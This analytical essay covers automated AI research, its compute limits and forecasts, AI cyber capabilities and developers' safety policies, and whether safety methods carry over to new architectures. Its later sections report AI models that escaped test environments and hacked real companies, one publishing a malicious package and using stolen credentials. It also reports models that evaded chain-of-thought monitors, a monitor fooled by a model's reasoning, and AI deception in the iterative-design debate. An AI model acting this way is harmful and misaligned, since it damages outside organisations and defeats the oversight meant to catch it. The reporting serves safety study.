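Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that compute is a weaker constraint than estimates from other industries imply. His *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to Epoch AI, which had cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same elasticity held for AI research, with compute and labour weighted equally, research could reach only about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers there were. Other published estimates for the wider economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

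Davidson finds any limit below 10 implausible. Very capable AI researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failures early. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Davidson answers the objection that only experiments close to full size count by pointing to the past ten years. Training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

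This is a good reply to the claim that large experiments are indispensable. But the leading companies also doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025, which may have made up for some of the missing experiments. The case for smaller experiments also depends on how well their results carry over to large models, and the tests by Zhao and colleagues showed that results about architectures carry over poorly. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better.

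Choosing experiments better may help more than shrinking them. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the short search that found CFDN supports the same conclusion.

Davidson's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0. A shortage of compute would then barely slow research at first, but could seriously limit it after labour had grown 100,000-fold. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

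Training time is another obstacle. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought paper by Davidson and Daniel Eth, notes that training each new generation of AI could take months. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving a model after its main training instead of starting again. That doesn't help much in a search for new architectures, because laboratories usually have to train each new design from scratch.

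### What one trial costs

In 2025 a forum commenter estimated that a training run using roughly a human lifetime's compute would cost $200,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy 5,000 runs.

The price of a run depends on how much computation a lifetime involves. By Cotra's figures, a lifetime takes about 10^24 FLOP, which the $4.1 billion cluster described earlier could do in about seven hours. If the cluster's chips last four years, the hardware for one run costs about $840,000, before electricity and staff. Newer chips do more calculation per dollar. If that amount has grown by 30 percent a year for three years, the hardware for a run now costs about $380,000, and $1 billion buys about 2,600 runs. The commenter's figure was somewhat low for a run of this size.

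| Size of one trial | FLOP | Approximate hardware cost | Trials for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for a brain-like algorithm | 2 × 10^22 | $8,000 | 130,000 |
| A human lifetime, from Cotra's figures | 10^24 | $380,000 | 2,600 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | $7.7 million | 130 |

The feasible size of a search depends far more on how large a trial must be to recognise a good design than on the exact price of chips. If 2 × 10^22 FLOP per trial is enough, one large company could afford a search on roughly the scale the engineer imagined. If each trial has to be as large as GPT-4, even a billion dollars would pay for only a small search.

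The agents cost much less to run than the larger trials. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at customer prices. At $600 a day, one lifetime-sized run costs as much as 630 days of agent use. A laboratory would save money by having several agents examine each proposal before it trained anything.

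### Whether faster research would keep accelerating

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop keeps speeding up depends on the return to research, meaning how many times algorithms double in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles AI labour. Progress then accelerates if the return is above 1. If the return is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

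*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates this return at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill also found that accounting for compute cuts the effective return to about a third, which is below 1. The same history can therefore imply either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much researchers need experiments.

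*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that this calculation combines. One lets AI do research tasks that only people could do before, and the other lets the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both happen quickly enough. If only the second happens, the tasks that still need people hold up research. If only the first happens, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

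The estimated returns were 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The estimates were very uncertain, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of those gains disagree widely, as the previous section showed. The model leaves out experiment compute, and including it as a further constraint could only lower the 49 percent.

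Cunningham and colleagues used recent experience to estimate how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic staff had estimated that AI quadrupled their output, and the index had risen 16 points since coding agents appeared, which implies a gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. A doubling would imply about 4 percent per point. They expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve, so the feedback could still become strong enough to sustain acceleration.

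They also expect AI to speed up some kinds of research more than others. It should help most with work that researchers can check using little compute, such as making existing models run faster, and less with architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Rapid progress on AI software might therefore include relatively little progress on new designs.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the same group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, largely because it assumes a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. In the model, skill at choosing experiments, which researchers call taste, improves with each generation of AI. The model allows for a limit from compute, but its 90 percent range for the speed of research with unlimited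 coding labour is still wide, at 2 to 201 times normal, according to a forum user's summary.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a simpler alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. The model's median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research and development is late 2032, and in most simulations research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. This growth doesn't require full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, but it does rely on continued growth in compute, so the result doesn't imply that software improvements alone could achieve the same.

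### What laboratories reported in 2026

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median respondent in a March poll of 130 research staff estimated that the latest model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

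A better measure for mass experiment is the share of research that AI finishes alone. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. However, the people supervising this work may still be doing the most important part of it.

OpenAI reports a similar shift. Before June, its researchers' agents worked fewer total hours than the researchers did, but by mid-August the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown a lot, so agents don't explain the whole increase. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Among their successful tasks that would have taken a person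 four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

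AI has increased researchers' productivity more than it has sped up research as a whole. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Estimates of how productive researchers would have to become to double the pace of research differ greatly. In July METR (2026) guessed about 3.5 times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a guess of about 5 times. Anthropic had said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which Redwood interprets as researchers being about 40 times as productive.

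Each guess corresponds to an elasticity in the earlier formula, if a is 0.5 and compute stays fixed.

| Estimate | Gain in labour needed to double progress | Elasticity | Maximum speed with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 times | 1.5 | No limit |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.74 | 7 times |
| Anthropic, in Redwood's interpretation | 40 times | 0.51 | 2.1 times |

These elasticities are only illustrative, because a smaller weight on labour would fit the same guesses with a higher elasticity, and a faster researcher isn't quite the same as several extra ones. A laboratory with millions of agents could work hundreds of times as fast on the same chips if METR is right, but could hardly do more than double its speed if Anthropic is right. In the second case, a mass experiment would have to wait for more computing power.

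### How soon a new kind of design might arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of an advance as important as the transformer within about three years at 25 percent. He bases this estimate on the timing of past great advances, not on a model of research.

The estimate relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If T years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T/(T + t). The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of a successor within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five.

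Alexander considers two objections. The first is that new ideas may be getting harder to find, but Alexander argues that the number of researchers is growing quickly and that AI will soon add to it. The second is that a new design might take years to become useful, as the transformer did. Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time building larger models and now have enough computing power to scale up a promising design quickly.

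The formula also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years, so it is hardly a forecast of rapid change. It rests on one interval, whose length depends on what counts as a great advance. Alexander's own list includes training models to reason step by step, in 2024. If that was as important as the transformer, the formula gives a 25 percent chance of another great advance within eight months. Measuring research effort instead of years also changes the answer. If effort doubles every year, the total since 2017 will grow by a third in about five months. The chance of a great advance within those five months would then be 25 percent, unless ideas were becoming harder to find at the same time.

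Alexander is more persuasive on what companies would do if scaling stopped working. He thinks they would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had, until one of them worked. That would be a mass experiment on published proposals. A few months seems optimistic, though, given how few published improvements have held up when tested again.

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most worked at universities, and they answered before most of the advances of the past two years. Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's architectures and training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose research problems. But it points out that great discoveries are years apart and that most progress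 between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well.

Forecasts of automated research vary just as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, since a system could build its successor without making effective compute grow three times as fast.

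Even very fast research might change the world slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. Hospitals and courts, for example, can't reorganise every time a better model appears. Slow adoption would give people more time to learn from weaker systems in use, but it wouldn't slow a search inside a company. A laboratory could go from a near-miss to a much more capable design while other organisations were still deciding whether to use the model it released the year before.

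## How dangerous capabilities have appeared so far

Whether a company catches a near-miss in time depends on what it tests for and what it has agreed to do about the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each set this out in a written safety policy. The policies name abilities that could help cause grave harm, such as breaking into computer systems or designing biological weapons, and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections.

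### What the safety policies say

OpenAI first published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, well before its models came close to the abilities it describes. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level when it could meaningfully help people do real damage, according to Fortune (2026). A model at the much higher Critical level can attack many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws and devise new attacks that exploit them.

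Each level brings extra safeguards. For a High model, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automatic monitors to send high-risk requests to a weaker model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical, the highest level, OpenAI isolated it more strictly, encrypted its saved copies and monitored its tool use. OpenAI still released Astra widely with these safeguards in place.

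Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires regular reports on the risks of the company's models, and an update whenever a new model is significantly more capable. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it compresses two years of progress in AI research into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview concludes that the model did not cross this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. On one unpublished machine learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, while its predecessor rediscovered two. External testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four insights.

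Mythos Preview is also the best-known model that a company has held back because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's staff looked at what the model could do and judged a general release too risky. According to the system card, this decision did not stem from the policy's requirements.

### How the tests work

Most cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its exercises into four levels of difficulty, and those at the hardest level usually require more than ten years of experience. But a real attack links many steps across many machines, so AISI also builds practice networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to capture completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

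The practice networks have no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that a model that finishes one of these networks can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access. The evaluation does not show whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises, in each of ten trials, so Cybench can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. AISI has moved from questions in a chat window to capture-the-flag exercises and then to practice networks, and now plans to use networks with active defences. The engineer's critic in the early forum debate about mass experiment had predicted that researchers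 would keep writing harder tests.

### From 30-second tasks to restricted models

Researchers often measure an AI model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person. Lyptus Research estimates, according to The Decoder, that models went from 30-second tasks in 2019 to tasks of about three hours in early 2026. Task length doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, and every 5.7 months from 2024.

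| Date | System | Result | Probable source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 30-second tasks | Starting point |
| Early 2024 | Best models of the time | Barely able to do beginners' tasks | Mostly scale |
| April 2025 | Best models of the time | First successes on expert tasks | Probably training to reason |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Very capable, but below High | Probably training on software work |
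| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Probably training on coding and security |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | First to finish The Last Ones | Research advances that Anthropic keeps secret |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Best open-weight model at hacking | Later training only |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | First to reach Critical | Unclear |

The early gains came mainly from larger transformers, as with AI progress in general. The faster doubling since 2024 coincides with training models to reason step by step, although the timing alone is weak evidence that this training caused it. For the Codex models, OpenAI emphasised training on real software tasks. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities.

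Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and traced the model's gains to advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. But it has kept those advances secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included changes to the model's architecture.

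GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), provides the cleanest comparison. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's learning from its main body of text. With no change in architecture or size, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. On a similar test with a two-hour limit, it succeeded on 105 tasks, up from 29 for GLM-5.2.

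Z.ai had changed the architecture earlier, when it gave GLM-5 the sparse attention that DeepSeek had developed. According to the paper *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), it did this to reduce training and running costs. The savings may have allowed more training, but Z.ai did not choose the design to give the model a new ability.

Z.ai reports that hacking ability developed faster than expected as post-training expanded, and Anthropic describes it as a result of better coding, so neither company had quite planned it. This counts against the engineer's belief that a search would not produce abilities its benchmark didn't reward. A benchmark that rewarded writing software would probably favour designs that are also good at hacking.

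### Gradual progress with sudden results

Many less capable systems came before the restricted ones. In AISI's comparison, none of the eight earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic that tried The Last Ones, a 32-step test, finished it. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the test in three of ten attempts.

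Still, the latest progress was abrupt by some measures. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test with some of the browser's protections removed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

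Steady improvement can look sudden when a task has many steps. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row and has the same chance of success at each. At 90 percent per step, it finishes the task 3 percent of the time. At 96 percent it finishes 27 percent of the time, and at 98 percent about half the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the example helps explain how models could improve for years before one completed an attack. A test that counts completed steps therefore gives much earlier warning than one that records only success or failure.

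This is good evidence that weaker systems would appear before a dangerous one, but poor evidence that they would be varied. The public designs in the sequence are versions of the transformer, and the best-documented jump involved no new design. Astra's gain isn't evidence either way while its source is unclear. A search across very different architectures might not give developers the same orderly series of warnings, because they could no longer compare each model with a slightly weaker one of similar design.

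### Models that entered real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, within a day of starting, found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

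The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises without the usual safeguards against hacking. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the activity.

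Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Separately, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a British test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

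Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's models had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Models from four leading developers had then done much the same thing, so it is hard to blame one company's methods.

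Developers already knew that these models could hack, because the tests were meant to measure that ability. They did not expect the models to ignore signs that a target was real, and only accidents revealed this willingness to misuse the ability. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

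Anthropic had already recorded milder examples of the same behaviour. Mythos Preview had searched recklessly for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical. The January break-in was a much stronger warning, but nobody noticed it in the records until August. If someone had read the record at the time, Anthropic would have known about the problem before it tested Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5. This is a real example of the difficulty with unattended searches, where near-misses come first but people learn of them too late.

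More capable models also were not always more reckless. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. But if the difference is real, a less capable system can be more dangerous in this respect, so ranking designs by capability would not rank them by danger.

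### Whether the warnings changed anything

The weaker models did help developers prepare. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in late 2025 but expected its models to cross that threshold soon, according to its description of the model. When GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new model had reached High, but treated it as High and activated the safeguards.

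Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview. Early signs during training led it, for the first time, to spend 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing widespread use inside the company. It then gave 11 major partners and more than 40 other organisations access to find and repair flaws in important software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In direct response to this near-miss, it also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

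Governments also began to influence releases. OpenAI reports that it released its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, although the models were rated only High.

None of this stopped companies from building stronger models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released its first Critical model three months after that. In November Anthropic offered the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 for general use, with strong safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still calls it a risk to make models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available. The warnings did give defenders a head start and lead the companies to improve their safeguards.

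### How soon others followed

A company that restricts its own model can't restrict its competitors. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, so the comparable closed models date from January or February, around the time that OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

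Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models lagged by four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. At the recent doubling rate, a six-month lag means that open models can handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed models.

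How GLM-5.3 compares with leading models depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models at finding known flaws on the CyberGym test. But it led by less than one point, and Epoch AI suspects that models have nearly reached the maximum possible score on CyberGym. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0 percent.

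If the same lag continued, an open model would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would reproduce such a large jump, and none had done so by mid-October, when Epoch AI made its estimate. The lag could be longer if an advance depends on a secret method than if competitors can reproduce it by training longer.

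Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Its weights have since become public, and the model page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. A developer can't monitor private copies, remove them or force their owners to keep the safeguards. Epoch AI later showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have about half a year between the first closed model with a given ability and an open model with the same ability, which can't be withdrawn. That is far longer than the days or hours in the fastest imagined searches, but many organisations would struggle to replace old software in that time.

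### Disagreement about the danger

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, sceptics accused it of exaggerating, pointing out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning flaws into attacks.

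The case was weaker for finding flaws in the first place. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview revealed only one minor flaw to the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. People who judged the model by its results on curl could reasonably disagree with people who judged it by its results on Firefox about how dangerous it was.

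Test results also depend on how much effort testers put in. In the Lyptus estimates, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, a difference equal to about ten months of progress at the recent doubling rate. A tester with a small token budget could rate a model as a near-miss when a determined attacker would already find it dangerous. Results can also change between versions of the same model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished a second AISI network, which the original had failed to finish a month earlier.

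Anthropic's judgement of the break-ins changed within weeks. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, and was somewhat reassured by the research model's decision to stop. By September it had rerun parts of the episodes with altered evidence. Mythos 5 carried on even when given clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model usually continued its attack when staff restarted it from earlier points, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now regards biased reasoning and recklessness as the main problems.

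Automatic monitoring had mixed results. In tests, Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A mass experiment with thousands of designs would produce too many records for people to read, so its operators would have to rely on monitors like these to recognise a near-miss.

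## What varied architectures would mean for safety work and regulation

If many weaker designs appear before a dangerous one, researchers could study what goes wrong in them and fix it in time. The problems would have to be visible in the early designs, somebody would have to act on them, and the lessons would have to apply to the next design. Even if each condition held independently for 80 percent of problems, developers would solve only about half of all problems in advance. A wide variety of architectures could make problems easier to find but the lessons harder to reuse.

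### Problems that stay hidden

Engineers usually improve a product by building it, watching it fail and fixing the fault. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues that people should prepare for cases where this process breaks down for advanced AI. A sudden jump in capability might leave no time for a second attempt. Even if progress is slow, an AI might behave well in order to deceive people, or training might reward it for hiding its faults. People might also not know which faults to look for, or have no way to measure what they want.

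In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI gives somebody working plans for a fusion generator, but nobody thinks to ask whether the generator could also serve as a bomb. Asking would help only if somebody could check the answer. Wentworth also cites leaded petrol as a case where people missed the key problem. A reader objected that its inventors knew lead was harmful and sold the petrol for profit anyway, and suggested the gases that damaged the ozone layer as a better example of a missed problem.

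Wentworth is especially critical of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model can earn a high rating by having no faults or by hiding them, so the method can make problems harder to see. One critic replied that Wentworth treated the design loop as either working or failing. The critic argued that the method fixes some problems and hides others, so better research on it could turn a narrow failure into a success. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the problems their customers notice anyway, and that a little more of the same work very rarely makes the difference. The critic's view fits most engineering better, but it offers little help with faults that nobody can see.

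Max Harms gave a longer reply in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines a very cautious project with a roughly human-level AI that mostly accepts correction, and asks whether the staff could gradually make the AI fully safe. He puts the chance of doom at 25 percent from a capability jump, 50 percent from deception and 70 percent from the staff's confusion about what to aim for. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Harms regards this as thinking aloud. He agrees with Wentworth that the plan would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know that in advance.

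Wentworth objected that training an AI to report its own bad thoughts rewards reports that sound right, whether or not the AI has examined its thoughts. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see understanding, but can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for explanations, and each success is some evidence of it. That argument is fair for a student who isn't trying to fool the teacher, but weaker for an AI that knows what the tests look like. Researchers can also examine the AI's internal activity, however.

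Examining many designs helps researchers find a fault if the reasons it goes unseen differ between designs. If a fault is visible in only 5 percent of designs, researchers who examine 20 independent designs have a 64 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and with 100 designs the chance is over 99 percent. But if the fault is invisible because nobody has written a test for it, examining more designs won't reveal it.

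### Warnings that change little

A recent dispute about reading models' reasoning shows how hard it can be to act on a visible problem. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use automatic monitors to check it for signs of bad intentions. This method depends on how transformers work. A transformer can send results from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing words, so any long series of steps has to pass through the text.

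Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that new architectures could let models reason in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would prevent monitors from following their reasoning. They advised developers to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing the model. The paper's many co-authors came from most of the leading AI companies and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

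In September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used a looped transformer. This kind of network passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes each word, so it can do more reasoning between words. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the report, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that current leading models, including Astra, were still within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, meaning the number of calculation steps a model can do before it has to write something down.

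OpenAI had followed part of the 2025 advice. It tested Astra and admitted a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could read its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade its monitors when testers told it to, but was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security rules. Releasing Astra may have been reasonable on that evidence, but OpenAI did so without solving the monitoring problem it had found and published.

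Fortune (2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its looped design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

### Whether safety methods carry over

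Most tools for looking inside language models come from work on transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes part of the field's success to the transformer's design. Each layer adds its results to a shared running total, the residual stream, so researchers can separate one layer's contribution from another's. They might not be able to do this in a network with a different design.

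The first broad test, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), was encouraging. It applied three of these tools to Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent designs, and most of them worked. One tool changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Another reads the model's developing prediction partway through the network. The third is a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, used here to find the correct answer inside a model trained to give wrong ones. Changing behaviour was somewhat less effective than in transformers. The largest shift was about 15 percentage points in Mamba, compared with about 20 in a transformer of similar size.

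Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, went further by moving a detector from one architecture to another. They trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from a transformer's internal activity, then rotated its coordinates to match those of Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. On the hardest category of requests, which they had kept out of training, the transferred probe scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained directly on Falcon-Mamba scored 0.78. The two networks seem to represent harmful requests in much the same way, even though they process text very differently.

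The method still needed adjusting for each new design. Bosco and Srinivasan had to find where in each network to take the reading, and settings copied from one model to another failed. The results were also weaker for RWKV than for Falcon-Mamba. An engineer could easily make these adjustments for one new architecture, but a laboratory searching automatically through thousands of designs would have to automate them or make them only for the finalists.

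Text diffusion models needed larger changes. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied two of them with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features that people can often recognise. They had to choose whether to read the words the model had already filled in or those still hidden, and how to repeat each intervention at every revision. The features were understandable, and intervening on them often changed the model's behaviour more effectively than in ordinary language models. But diffusion models usually still contain a transformer, so the study tests a new way of generating text more than a new kind of network.

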